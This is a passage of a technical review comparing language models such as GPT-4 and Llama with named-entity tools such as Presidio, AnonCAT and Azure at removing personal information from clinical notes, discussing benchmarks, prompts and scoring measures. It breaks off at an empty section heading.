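# Language models and named-entity detectors compared at finding and removing personal information in text

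## How the two kinds of detector work and what they are asked to find

De-identification means removing or replacing the parts of a text that could reveal who a person is. Hospitals do this to clinical notes before researchers read them, courts to judgments before publishing them, and universities to student essays and forum posts. American sources call the identifying information PII (personally identifiable information), or PHI (protected health information) when it is in a health record. The term "personal information" covers both.

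Two kinds of software do much of the work of finding and removing personal information in text. A named-entity detector labels strings of fixed types, such as people, places, dates and telephone numbers, and a further step masks them. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates text in response to instructions, so a user can ask it in ordinary words to remove anyone the text names or describes. Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization*, describe named-entity recognition as the long-standing basis of the field and often the first pass in larger systems, but find it weak on identifiers that a text only implies. Since 2023 researchers have been testing whether language models handle these identifiers better, and what new errors they make.

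### What has to come out of a text

An invented hospital note shows where the difficulty lies:

> Ruth Amadi's son was admitted on Friday. The headmaster of Colby School drove him in. Mr Pell says the boy has been depressed.

Mr Pell is the headmaster. The note mentions three people a total of five times, not counting pronouns. Only two of those mentions are names, "Ruth Amadi" and "Mr Pell". "Ruth Amadi's son" and "the headmaster of Colby School" are descriptive references, phrases that identify a person without giving that person's name (the first contains a name, but it is his mother's). Each contains a role noun, a word for a job, office or relationship. "The boy" is also a descriptive reference, but it identifies a particular person only because "Ruth Amadi's son" came earlier. Coreferent mentions are expressions in one text that refer to the same person. The son and Mr Pell each have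 two here.

Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, separate direct identifiers, which point to one person on their own (a full name, a medical record number), from indirect ones, which do so only in combination. Gender, birth date and postal code, each harmless alone, together single out between 63 and 87% of the US population, by an estimate they cite. Nobody can list every indirect identifier. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Anyone who can open Colby School's website can name the headmaster in our example, because a school normally has only one at a time.

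US and European law treat this differently. HIPAA, the US health privacy rule, lists 18 types of identifying information, including names, dates and record numbers, and a hospital complies if it protects its data according to the list. Pilán and colleagues object that the 18 types are far from exhaustive, and they refuse to call the result anonymisation. The test in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is whether a person can be identified, directly or indirectly, and there is no such list. Ford and colleagues explain that in the UK and the EU, data count as anonymous only if identification is unlikely by any means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, and that notes stripped only of direct identifiers remain personal data. Whether a person is identifiable can also depend on who reads the note. A researcher in another city may be unable to identify the boy, but a teacher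 at Colby School would recognise him at once.

A fixed list of types suits a program built to detect those types, and Pilán and colleagues credit the HIPAA rule with making the task easier to standardise in medicine. The European test requires someone to judge each document, so it can't be turned into a list.

### Named-entity detectors

Microsoft Presidio, an open-source toolkit, shows the usual steps. (Engineers at Microsoft maintain it, with a note that it is not an official Microsoft product.)

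The program first splits the text into tokens. According to Applied Language Technology's *Processing texts using spaCy*, a token is usually a word between spaces, and punctuation marks are separate tokens. The first sentence of the note becomes "Ruth", "Amadi", "'s", "son", "was", "admitted", "on", "Friday" and a full stop.

A trained tagger then labels each token. Presidio's default tagger comes from spaCy, a free language-processing library, and was trained on texts in which people had marked the entities. It labels each token as beginning an entity, continuing one or being outside any entity, and it gives the type of each entity. "Ruth" begins a person's name and "Amadi" continues it, "Friday" is a date, and the other tokens are outside any entity.

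This design allows each token only one label, and labelled spans cannot overlap, according to spaCy's *EntityRecognizer*. In the note, once "Ruth Amadi" is labelled as a person, those two tokens cannot also be part of the longer phrase "Ruth Amadi's son", which refers to somebody else. The algorithm also relies on the decisive evidence being near the start of an entity, which is true of names but often not of long phrases. Prodigy's *Named Entity Recognition*, the manual of an annotation tool that works with spaCy, recommends a different kind of model for longer or nested phrases.

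Alongside the tagger, Presidio runs pattern rules. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* calls each of these components a recognizer. The rule for credit cards looks for 12 to 19 digits and then applies a checksum, an arithmetic test that most random strings of digits fail. Other rules use context, so digits near the word "phone" score higher than the same digits alone. Microsoft's *Customizing Presidio Analyzer* demonstrates an overly broad rule that matches any run of digits and so marks "510" in "I live in 510 Broad st." In a clinical note, that rule would delete every dose and every blood pressure. The document also warns that recognizers can both miss personal information and flag text that isn't personal.

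Some hospitals can also use their own records to find names. Ford and colleagues describe the system at South London and Maudsley, a mental-health trust, which takes the patient's name from the record system and searches for it in that patient's notes. They report precision and recall of 98% (both terms are explained below). This kind of lookup is hard to improve on for finding the patient's name, but it would not find the name of Mr Pell, who is in the boy's file only because somebody wrote about him.

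The detector reports each finding as a type, a start and end position, and a score. In Microsoft's *Configuring the NER model*, the test sentence is "Bill Clinton used to be the president of the United States". The detector marks "Bill Clinton" as a person and "the United States" as a location, both with a score of 0.6, and does not mark "the president". The 0.6 is a default set by the programmer, because spaCy's models do not generally give a confidence for each finding. A separate component then replaces, deletes or encrypts the marked strings. Ford and colleagues point out that an advantage of replacing real names with invented ones is that a reader cannot tell which of the remaining names are real ones the detector missed.

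The detector looks for the types of entity on its list. Microsoft defines an entity in Presidio as a span of text that can "directly identify an individual", and its *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists twelve types for use anywhere, plus national ones such as passport and tax numbers. The list has no type for organisations, occupations or relationships. Even "Colby School" may stay in the text unless the user adds organisations, as the Clinton example does.

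Some detectors have longer lists of types. NVIDIA offers one with more than 55 categories, and a Microsoft cloud service has a category for job types and roles, which Microsoft's *Supported Personally Identifiable Information (PII) entity categories* calls PersonType. A detector with such a category can find "headmaster", but it cannot tell which roles help identify someone. It marks the nurse who took a temperature as well as the one headmaster of a named school. Pilán and colleagues make the same criticism about dates and places, since detectors of this kind mask every instance, whether or not it helps anyone identify the person.

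The user gets a text unchanged outside the marked spans and a record of which recognizer made each decision. Teaching the tagger a new type of entity is laborious because it requires a labelled dataset, according to Microsoft's *spaCy/Stanza NLP engine*.

### Three ways to use a language model

The most direct method is to give the language model the whole text and ask it to return the text with gaps or placeholders in place of personal details. The user writes no rules and labels no data. Zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction, while few-shot prompting adds a handful of worked examples. DeID-GPT, an early system, used zero-shot prompting with GPT-4 on medical texts. According to a survey by Deußer and colleagues, its developers reported that it was highly accurate and preserved the structure of the text. Language models can also revise the text more extensively. In RUPTA, another system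 in the survey, they repeatedly rate a draft for privacy and usefulness and then edit it.

The weakness is that the model generates every word of the output, including the words that should stay the same. It can drop a sentence, correct a spelling, or add something that no clinician wrote. It may change "depressed" to "low in mood", which means something different to a psychiatrist. It may also replace "Mr Pell" with "the headmaster", which removes the name but leaves the man as easy to find as before. If the instruction allows only gaps, a program can catch altered wording by checking that the text between the gaps occurs in the original, in the same order. This check doesn't work if the model is free to rephrase. Deußer and colleagues conclude from tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that such models keep the text fluent but still have problems with consistency and completeness.

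In a second method, the model only lists the strings to remove, and an ordinary program removes them. *Building custom entity recognition models*, a guide from NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, gives working code for this. The prompt defines four types (person names, locations, organisations, and dates or times), specifies the output format and gives one worked example. The model returns pairs such as "Ole Nordmann" and "PERSON", and the program searches the text for every occurrence of each string. NAV warns that language models are poor at counting character positions, which the model could be asked to return instead of strings.

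The program now leaves everything outside the listed strings unchanged, and it removes a listed name wherever it recurs. But passing a list from the model to the program introduces new faults. If the model corrects a misspelt name while copying it into the list, the search finds nothing and the misspelt name stays in the text. NAV's code ignores word boundaries when it matches strings, so removing the name "Ann" would also remove the first three letters of "Annual review". It also caps the model's answer at 256 tokens, which a long letter full of names could exceed. The code is a short demonstration, and a programmer can fix most of these faults, but anyone who builds such a system has to consider them.

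NAV's prompt asks for names, places, organisations and dates, much the same list as a named-entity detector has. A language model that followed it perfectly on the hospital note would return "Ruth Amadi", "Friday", "Colby School" and "Mr Pell", and leave "the boy" and "the headmaster of" in place. To catch those too, the user has to ask for more, such as every phrase that refers to a person by role, relationship or circumstance. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably models then find those phrases, and how much useful information is lost. A model with that instruction may also strip out the fact that the patient is a boy, or that somebody from his school brought him in, and a psychiatrist may need both.

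The third method is to train a language model as a tagger. Developers take a model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which reads a passage as a whole instead of generating it word by word, and train it further on texts in which people have marked the personal information. The fine-tuned model labels each token, as spaCy's tagger does, and cannot alter the text. NAV observes that generative models often do worse at this than smaller models like BERT. A generative model reads from left to right, so it labels "Colby" before it reaches "School"; researchers have improved results by removing that restriction. Developers can also fine-tune a generative model to write out the list of strings, usually by training a small set of added weights and freezing the rest.

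Fine-tuning needs marked-up text, which is hard to get in medicine. Ford and colleagues explain that people outside a patient's clinical team are usually not allowed to see the real identifiers, so few people can do the marking, and developers of English-language systems have often relied on one public collection. A fine-tuned model also learns what its annotators counted as personal information. If they marked names and dates but not "the headmaster of Colby School", the model will learn to leave such descriptions unmarked too.

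A hospital that prompts a language model needs no training data, but if the model runs on another company's servers, the hospital has to establish that it may lawfully send its notes there. Running an open model in-house avoids this transfer, and NAV strongly advises using a machine with a graphics processor to do so.

Software separates the two kinds of detector less sharply than the literature does. Presidio now has a recognizer that calls a language model. It is off by default and can run alongside the pattern rules and the tagger. According to Microsoft's *Language Model-based PII/PHI Detection (Experimental Feature)*, what this recognizer finds depends on the model, the prompt and the examples. Two tests of Presidio can therefore involve rather different detectors.

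### Test sets and scores

Two public collections recur in the clinical studies. The i2b2/n2c2 2014 set, named after the research programme that ran a de-identification contest on it, consists of hospital records in which annotators marked the identifiers and put invented ones in their place. MIMIC-III holds intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, with the real identifiers already taken out of the notes. (Ford and colleagues place the 2014 contest on MIMIC-III, but the two are separate collections.)

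To score a detector, researchers compare its output with the annotators' marks. Recall is the share of what should go that the detector removed. Precision is the share of what it removed that should have gone, so low precision means over-redaction, the loss of text that was never personal information. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ford and colleagues give best figures of 0.97 for recall and 0.75 for precision for De-ID, an early rule-based program for nursing notes. If both come from the same run, F1 is about 0.85. A program with the two figures swapped would have the same F1 but miss 25 of every 100 identifiers, compared with three for De-ID. F1 gives equal weight to a leaked name and a needlessly deleted word, which hardly any hospital would accept, so recall and precision must be reported with it.

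Recall also depends on what annotators mark. Suppose a detector masks "Ruth Amadi", "Friday", "Colby School" and "Mr Pell" in the hospital note. The note then reads, "PERSON's son was admitted on DATE. The headmaster of ORGANISATION drove him in. PERSON says the boy has been depressed." If annotators had marked only these four strings, the detector has found all of them and masked nothing else, so recall, precision and F1 all equal 1.

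Now count by mention, and ask how many of the five references to people are fully masked.

| Person | Mentions | Left after masking | Every mention masked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Amadi | "Ruth Amadi" | nothing | yes |
| Her son | "Ruth Amadi's son"; "the boy" | "'s son"; "the boy" | no |
| Mr Pell | "The headmaster of Colby School"; "Mr Pell" | "The headmaster of" | no |

The detector fully masks two mentions, which gives a recall of 0.4. If a person counts as protected only when every mention of them is masked, the detector protects only Ruth Amadi, one of three people, or 0.33. Pilán and colleagues adopted a related rule for their collection of court judgments, reasoning that an identifier stays hidden only if all its occurrences do.

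The strict count is too harsh in one respect. "PERSON's son" tells a stranger almost nothing, and "the headmaster of ORGANISATION" could be any of thousands of people. Counting by person measures whether every mention has been removed, not whether somebody could still work out who the person is. But the reader who matters may not be a stranger, and a hospital porter who knows that a local headmaster drove a pupil to the ward that week can work out all the missing names.

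Ford and colleagues also mention scoring by document, where a document fails if the detector misses even one identifier in it. This produces much worse figures than counting strings. If each note holds ten identifiers and a detector misses 2% of them at random, about 18% of the notes will still contain at least one missed identifier.

Researchers can use only the units that their annotations allow. Pilán and colleagues found that nearly all earlier collections mark only strings of predefined types. Researchers using such a collection can report the four out of four but cannot compute the one in three, and Pilán and colleagues warn that such results may overestimate how much privacy a method provides.

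## The first tests on clinical notes, 2023–2025

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a team was testing it on hospital notes the same month. Four studies from the next two years reached very different results. GPT-4 was close to perfect in one study but missed a quarter of the identifiers in another that used notes from the same collection.

The models in these studies are now outdated. By 2026, *Anonymization of Portuguese Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* used Llama 3.1 and 3.3 as its baseline, and Koçak, Ismayilov and Akçali compared 11 open models, all running locally, in *De-identification of Turkish Electronic Health Records Using Local Large Language Models*. So the scores below don't show what a current model can do. How the researchers produced them matters more, because anyone who compares detectors has to make the same choices.

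### DeID-GPT

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *DeID-GPT*, used the i2b2 2014 collection, which holds 1,304 notes on 296 patients with diabetes. The annotators' labels cover names, professions, locations, ages, dates, contact details and identification numbers. Since the identifiers in this collection are invented, the team could send the notes to OpenAI without exposing a patient. (They point out that a hospital could not do this with its real notes.)

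The researchers tried two prompts, neither with a worked example. The short one asked the model to anonymise the note. The long one listed the categories of personal details to replace with a placeholder, giving "manager" as an example of a profession. Switching from the short prompt to the long one raised the accuracy of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, from 0.686 to 0.929, and that of GPT-4 from 0.908 to 0.99. Small errors in a prompt could make it fail. In one version, an extra full stop made ChatGPT fail to follow the command.

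For comparison, the team fine-tuned three taggers on the same collection. BERT scored 0.798, RoBERTa scored 0.947, and ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT further trained on the MIMIC-III notes, scored 0.974.

GPT-4 was tested on only 50 randomly chosen notes, while every other model processed the whole test set. GPT-4 had no public API at the time, so a team member ran the notes through OpenAI's website by hand.

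The long prompt also tells the model to "Redact any dates and IDs and numbers and record dates". A model that took this literally would delete every dose and laboratory value. Liu and colleagues report only accuracy, not precision, which would show whether GPT-4 did this.

### Why 99% accuracy says little

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It gives credit for ordinary words left alone as well as for identifiers removed:

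accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of identifiers removed and TN (true negatives) the number of ordinary words kept. FP (false positives) is the number of ordinary words removed by mistake, and FN (false negatives) the number of identifiers missed.

If a note has 1,000 words and 40 of them are personal, a program that removes nothing is right about the other 960, so its accuracy is 96%. A program with 99% accuracy makes ten mistakes. If all ten are missed identifiers, a quarter of the personal information is still in the note and recall is 0.75. If all ten are ordinary words deleted by mistake, recall is 1 and precision is 0.8. A hospital would treat the programs in these last two cases very differently, even though their accuracy is the same.

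The 4% in this example is realistic. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature and ran their own tests on two sets of notes. Based on their counts, about 4.7% of the tokens in each set were personal information.

GPT-4's 0.99 may not be accuracy in this sense. Liu and colleagues describe their measure as the percentage of sensitive entities removed, which is recall, but they print the accuracy formula above. Their other results don't make sense under either definition. The Llama models failed to produce coherent output, often just repeating the prompt, and still scored about 0.61. If the measure is recall, the models may have been credited with removing identifiers that disappeared along with the rest of the note. If it is accuracy over all words, 0.61 is far worse than the score for leaving the notes unchanged, and ChatGPT's 0.929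 is also worse. GPT-4's lead over ClinicalBERT is only 0.016 on 50 notes, and the paper leaves the measure unclear, so the result doesn't show that prompting beats fine-tuning.

### The same collection, with precision and recall

Sousa, Jantscher and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Electronic Health Record De-Identification in English and German*, tested GPT-4 and four other generative models on the full i2b2 test set of 514 notes. They asked each model to list the identifying strings, not to rewrite the note. The prompt contained rules for each category, strings to avoid and a template for the answer. A second version added a training note with its correct answers as an example. They chose the note with the most categories of personal information. The table gives their results.

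| Model | Precision, no example | Precision, one example | Recall, no example | Recall, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Giving the models one example improved both precision and recall for every model. Sousa and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer false positives, but that would explain only the higher precision. With one example, GPT-4 still missed about one identifier in eight. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* reports that GPT-4 also performed strongly with a handful of examples on records from a UK hospital group.

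RoBERTa did much better than GPT-4. After fine-tuning on the collection's 790 training notes, it had a recall of 0.964 and a precision of 0.953. It took about 0.03 seconds for a whole note, while GPT-4 took one to two seconds for a passage of 100 tokens. Nottingham, which won the i2b2 contest in 2014, also did much better than GPT-4, with the same recall as RoBERTa and a precision of 0.990.

The comparison favours the trained systems, which had learned from hundreds of notes marked according to the same guidelines as the test, while GPT-4 saw at most one. A hospital without marked-up notes of its own could not simply reproduce the RoBERTa result. The researchers also capped each answer from the generative models at 50 tokens, which may have cut some lists short.

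However, the researchers raised GPT-4's precision by removing drug names, diseases, percentages and medical words such as "ultrasound" from each model's list before scoring. Without this filter, GPT-4's precision with no example was 0.25, meaning that three out of four strings it listed were not personal information. Anyone who wants precision like that in the table has to build a similar filter.

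Sousa and colleagues report accuracy as well, and they print the same formula as Liu and colleagues. For GPT-4 with no example they give 0.41. The number only works out if they left the true negatives at zero, in which case the formula reduces to

accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = F1 / (2 − F1)

GPT-4's F1 with no example is 0.582, and dividing that by 1.418 (2 − 0.582) gives 0.41. The same calculation reproduces the reported figure of 0.635 for one example. The figures 0.41 and 0.99 are therefore not directly comparable, because they are different quantities with the same name.

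The German results are weaker evidence. GPT-3.5 translated the i2b2 notes, three radiologists checked the translation, and the team tested GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o on the 50 notes with the most categories. GPT-4's recall was 0.67 with no example and 0.81 with one, while GPT-4o's was 0.57 and 0.77. The team also tested both models on 15 radiology reports originally written in German, with invented names and dates replacing the real ones. These reports contained 25 items to find, and both models found 15, with or without an example. The example did change the number of wrong answers, which for GPT-4 fell from 21 to four, based on the published precision.

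### Discharge summaries in Jordan and letters in Dresden

Two groups used records from their own hospitals. One was Altalla’, Abdalla and colleagues, several of whom work at the King Hussein Cancer Center in Jordan. Their paper, *Evaluating GPT models for clinical note de-identification* (2025), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 discharge summaries. Aghakasiri and colleagues report that the prompts had no worked examples and that GPT-4 had 99.25% precision, 83.18% recall and 99.11% accuracy.

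Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because GPT-4 was 99% accurate but missed one identifier in six. GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.67, a precision of 0.34 and an accuracy of 0.79. A program that removed nothing would probably have been more accurate. GPT-4's errors were also the reverse of those it made on the i2b2 notes. Nearly everything it removed in the Jordan test was personal, while about half of what it listed on i2b2, when given no example, was not.

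Wiest and colleagues (2025) designed LLM-Anonymizer so that hospitals could use it without sending their notes elsewhere. It runs an open model on the hospital's own computers. The tool splits a letter into chunks of 4,000 characters, and for each chunk the model fills in a fixed form with the patient's first name, surname, birth name, date of birth, street, house number, postcode and patient number. An ordinary program then deletes those strings wherever they occur. The prompt contains no worked examples, and a constraint on the output allows the model to write only the form.

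They first tried this on 100 letters from the internal medicine department of Dresden's university hospital, in which one doctor had marked the personal information. Llama 3 70B, the largest Llama 3 model they tried, found an average of 97.9% of the characters marked as personal in each letter, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B found 97.6%. For the final study, on 250 letters, Aghakasiri and colleagues list a recall of 0.99 for both models and 0.82 for Microsoft's Presidio toolkit.

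Precision was poor in the final study, at about 0.5 for both Llama models (the reviewers read this off a graph). House numbers are one likely reason, because if a patient lives at number 7, the program deletes every 7 in the letter, including those in blood results. The models also did worst on house numbers. In the first trial, Llama 3 70B removed them completely from 75 of the 100 letters and Llama 3 8B from only 19.

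Presidio deleted 29% of what it should have kept, compared with 2% for the Llama models. Much of that 29% may be doctors' names and appointment dates, which another hospital might want removed. By default, Presidio looks for every person, place and date, but every item on the form is about the patient, so masking a doctor's name counts as an error if the name is not on the answer sheet. This broader search does not explain Presidio's recall of 0.82, which reflects patient details it left in the letter.

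The comparison leaves out an older method, which is to look up personal details in the hospital's own records, as at South London and Maudsley. Most hospitals already hold nearly everything the form asks for, so a language model is worth using only if it catches what a lookup would miss, such as misspelt names.

The first Dresden trial also shows that a hospital choosing by accuracy could pick a model that leaks more personal information. A small Llama 2 model adapted to German had an accuracy of 99.1% but found only 76.6% of the personal characters, so it missed nearly ten times as many as Llama 3 8B, which found 97.6%. Llama 3 8B had a lower accuracy, 97.3%, because it deleted more ordinary text.

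### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counted as personal. The i2b2 annotators marked doctors, hospitals and dates of treatment as well as the patient's own details, while the Dresden test counted only the eight fields on the form. In Dresden, the patient's name and date of birth appeared far more often than the address or patient number, and the first name and date of birth were also the easiest fields for every model. The two models could therefore be equally good, even though one had a recall of 0.99 on that task and the other 0.87 on i2b2.

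The unit of scoring matters almost as much. Suppose a detector removes only "Amadi" from "Ruth Amadi" in the hospital note. If scoring is by character, it has found half of the name. Sousa and colleagues required an exact match, so they would count both a missed name and a false positive. If scoring is by document, the whole note fails.

These measures can differ widely on real data, as they did for the Dresden letters. Llama 3 70B missed about 2% of the characters in personal information, yet 19 of the 100 letters still contained some personal information. With Llama 3 8B, 37 letters did. A hospital planning to release letters would surely want to know that more than one in three contains a leak, which it couldn't infer from a recall of 0.976.

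Scores can also differ because of how they are averaged. Aghakasiri and colleagues list an F1 of 89.73% for GPT-4 on the Jordanian summaries, but the precision and recall they give imply about 90.5%. A gap like this usually means that the scores were computed for each document or category and then averaged. Averaging by document gives a short summary with two identifiers the same weight as a long one with fifty.

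Results from different studies may not be comparable even when they use the same collection. ClinicalBERT was the best of three fine-tuned models in Liu and colleagues' study but the worst of four models in Sousa and colleagues' study, where its recall was 0.849. The two teams appear to have used different models with the same name, and Sousa and colleagues' training of theirs failed when they tried to go beyond three passes through the data.

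Other researchers could settle such questions by running all the detectors on the same notes, but the Jordanian and Dresden records are private. The i2b2 collection was the shared test set, but Aghakasiri and colleagues note that it had been "Temporarily Unavailable" for two years when they wrote. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse in Jordan than on i2b2 because the notes were different. That may be right, but they are comparing accuracy scores from two papers, and Liu and colleagues don't make clear what their score measures.

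### Jobs, relatives and descriptions

These studies provide very little evidence about whether a language model can find people whom a text describes without naming. The i2b2 labels include professions, so "headmaster" might have counted there, and the long DeID-GPT prompt explicitly included professions. But Liu and colleagues give one score for all categories together, so GPT-4 could have missed every profession in its 50 notes without much effect on that score. Sousa and colleagues also combine the categories, and they use HIPAA's list of 18, which does not mention jobs. The form used in Dresden did not include jobs either. The review gives scores for the Jordanian summaries but does not list the labels.

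None of the i2b2 categories or Dresden fields covers relationships, so "son" and "the boy" in the hospital note would have counted as ordinary words. A detector that removed them would have lost precision.

Sousa and colleagues told the models to avoid gendered words, and counted any answer containing "man", "woman", "Mr" or a few similar words as a sign of gender bias. They also counted any answer of more than five words as a hallucination, because the longest identifier marked in the test set has five. Under these rules, if a model had listed "the man who drove him in" as a reference to Mr Pell, the answer would have counted as both gender bias and a hallucination.

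## Oxford hospital records: GPT-4 and smaller models against purpose-built software

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (October 2025) compares five language models with four purpose-built tools on the same hospital records. Rachel Kuo, Andrew Soltan and colleagues drew 3,650 records from Oxford University Hospitals: 1,000 general radiology reports, 1,000 histopathology reports (pathologists' findings on tissue samples), and 1,650 requests and reports for X-rays, CT and MRI scans of the upper limb.

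The records contained 479,760 words, about 131 per record, and 17,496 of those words (3.65%) were personal. Two clinicians marked every record word by word, using a list based on the HIPAA categories, to which the team had added the names of hospitals and units, private healthcare organisations and some professional details. The clinicians differed only when one of them overlooked a word, never over whether a word should count. A list makes such agreement easy because nobody has to judge whether a description such as "the headmaster of Colby School" would identify Mr Pell.

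### Main results

The purpose-built tools were Microsoft's Azure de-identification service, AnonCAT from King's College London, and two taggers, based on RoBERTa and BERT, trained on the i2b2 collection. The language models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 mini and Gemma 7B). The team prompted each language model to replace every identifier with its category and output only the edited record, so the model had to write out the whole record again. They tried this with zero, one, five and ten worked examples.

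The scores below count single words, with 95% intervals in brackets. A word counts as found if the detector removed it under any label.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure service | 0.928 (0.922–0.934) | 0.950 (0.943–0.958) | 0.939 (0.934–0.944) |
| AnonCAT, fine-tuned | 0.978 (0.973–0.982) | 0.850 (0.843–0.858) | 0.910 (0.905–0.914) |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 0.874 (0.834–0.906) | 0.924 (0.914–0.933) | 0.898 (0.876–0.915) |
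| GPT-3.5, ten examples | 0.856 (0.812–0.892) | 0.807 (0.788–0.825) | 0.831 (0.807–0.851) |
| Phi-3 mini, ten examples | 0.297 (0.282–0.314) | 0.904 (0.892–0.915) | 0.448 (0.430–0.467) |
| Llama 3 8B, five examples | 0.077 (0.069–0.085) | 0.990 (0.983–0.995) | 0.198 (0.181–0.216) |
| Gemma 7B, ten examples | 0.021 (0.019–0.023) | 0.905 (0.885–0.923) | 0.041 (0.037–0.044) |
| One clinician, checked against a senior colleague | 0.967 (0.932–0.993) | 0.986 (0.971–0.997) | 0.977 (0.957–0.991) |

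For every 1,000 personal words, Azure missed about 50 and deleted 74 ordinary words. GPT-4 missed 76 and deleted 133, while AnonCAT missed 150 and deleted only 19. The F1 intervals of AnonCAT and GPT-4 overlap, so neither is clearly better on that measure. The difference would still matter to a hospital, since GPT-4 missed about half as many personal words as AnonCAT but deleted seven times as many ordinary ones.

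Kuo and colleagues describe Azure as approaching a clinician's performance. That is fair for F1, but Azure missed more than three times as many words as the clinician, who missed 14 in 1,000.

Users can make AnonCAT more aggressive. Kraljevic, Shek and colleagues (2023), in *Validating transformers for redaction of text from electronic health records*, explain that it gives each word a probability of belonging to each category and a probability of being ordinary text. The user can shrink the probability of ordinary text by a chosen fraction λ:

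p′(ordinary) = (1 − λ) × p(ordinary)

A larger λ makes the tool remove more words, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. AnonCAT's precision in Oxford was 0.978, so it could probably have given up some precision for higher recall, but Kuo and colleagues do not report trying this. The language models in this test had no equivalent setting, so a user could only change the prompt.

Microsoft had an interest in the outcome. One of its researchers supplied the Azure service, and a Microsoft grant covered the $1,000 computing costs. The makers of AnonCAT also supplied their tool for free. Kuo and colleagues state that no supplier or funder influenced the design or the analysis.

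### Recall by category

The team reports recall separately for four categories. The language models had ten examples.

| Detector | Names | Dates | Record numbers | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure service | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| AnonCAT, as supplied | 0.981 | 0.824 | 0.528 | 0.236 |
| AnonCAT, fine-tuned | 0.785 | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.987 |
| RoBERTa trained on i2b2 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.924 | 0.994 |
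| BERT trained on i2b2 | 0.963 | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| GPT-4 | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.994 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.911 | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.935 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.978 | 0.940 | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

As supplied, AnonCAT missed three-quarters of the phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospital's internal extensions and bleep numbers. The team then fine-tuned it on 365 of the records and tested it on the other 3,285, where it found nearly all the phone numbers. Kraljevic and colleagues had seen a similar improvement in London. They trained AnonCAT at King's College Hospital and moved it to Guy's and St Thomas', where it found 52% of hospital numbers and 70% of phone numbers. After training on local records, these figures rose to 100% and 99%. They estimate that a new site needs to mark up personal information in only 150 to 300 documents.

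Fine-tuning in Oxford also made AnonCAT much worse at finding names. It missed about 2% of them before tuning and more than 21% afterwards. Kuo and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of its earlier learning. Local training need not have this effect, since recall for names at Guy's and St Thomas' was 0.99 both before and after tuning. The Oxford team had also added eight new labels, which may have caused the decline. F1 alone would not have revealed the decline, because it rose from 0.851 to 0.910 with tuning, according to a preprint of the study, *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record deidentification*.

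Of the 6,901 words in the names category, 6,870 came from the names of healthcare workers and only 31 from those of patients or relatives. Yet Oxford University Hospitals' *Can AI models rival humans in anonymising patient data?* (2025), an announcement of the results, lists patient names first among the identifiers in the test. Azure missed about 875 personal words, so it could have missed every patient's name and still scored 0.950. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge having too few patient names to report on them separately. The test therefore gives hospitals hardly any evidence about how well the tools remove patients' names, which are the names hospitals most need to remove.

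The four categories in the table also leave out about 5,200 personal words, more than nine-tenths of which were professional details or the names of hospitals, units and outside organisations. The overall scores allow a rough estimate of how the detectors did on these words. GPT-4 missed about 1,330 words in total but only about 240 in the four categories, so it must have missed about a fifth of the rest. Azure missed about a tenth. GPT-4 was therefore at least as good as Azure on names and numbers, but worse on words about where staff worked and what they did.

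### "Dr" and other professional titles

Azure and the two i2b2 taggers remove titles such as "Dr" by default, but AnonCAT does not. Its original labels cover names, initials, addresses, contact details, dates of birth and identification numbers, but not a person's job. Kuo and colleagues thought that only some uses of the records would require removing titles. They scored the untuned AnonCAT without requiring it to remove titles, then added a label for titles and required the tuned version to remove them. The F1 scores before and after tuning, 0.851 and 0.910, are therefore for different tasks, and the tuned version had the harder one.

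In an early draft of the study, the team scored one fine-tuned AnonCAT with and without counting titles such as "Dr". Counting them lowered its recall by 11 points, from 0.787 to 0.676, which is more than the gap between Azure and GPT-4. F1 fell from 0.873 to 0.800, and precision stayed at 0.981. If that version removed almost no titles, about one marked word in seven must have been a title. The same draft swaps GPT-4's precision and recall, but the AnonCAT figures are consistent with one another.

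The score fell even though the software recognised people just as well. "Dr" reveals very little once the name is removed, although a more specific title may identify someone in a small department. If annotators marked other role nouns, a detector without a label for them would also have lower recall, however well it recognised names.

Titles are also the easiest role nouns to find, because there are few of them and they usually come directly before a name. The Oxford clinicians marked professional details only where they formed part of a healthcare worker's name or related to a patient. They would have marked the title in "Dr Pell", but not "the headmaster of Colby School", "son" or "the boy". A detector that can learn to remove "Dr" may still be unable to find a headmaster whose name appears two sentences later.

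### Zero to ten examples

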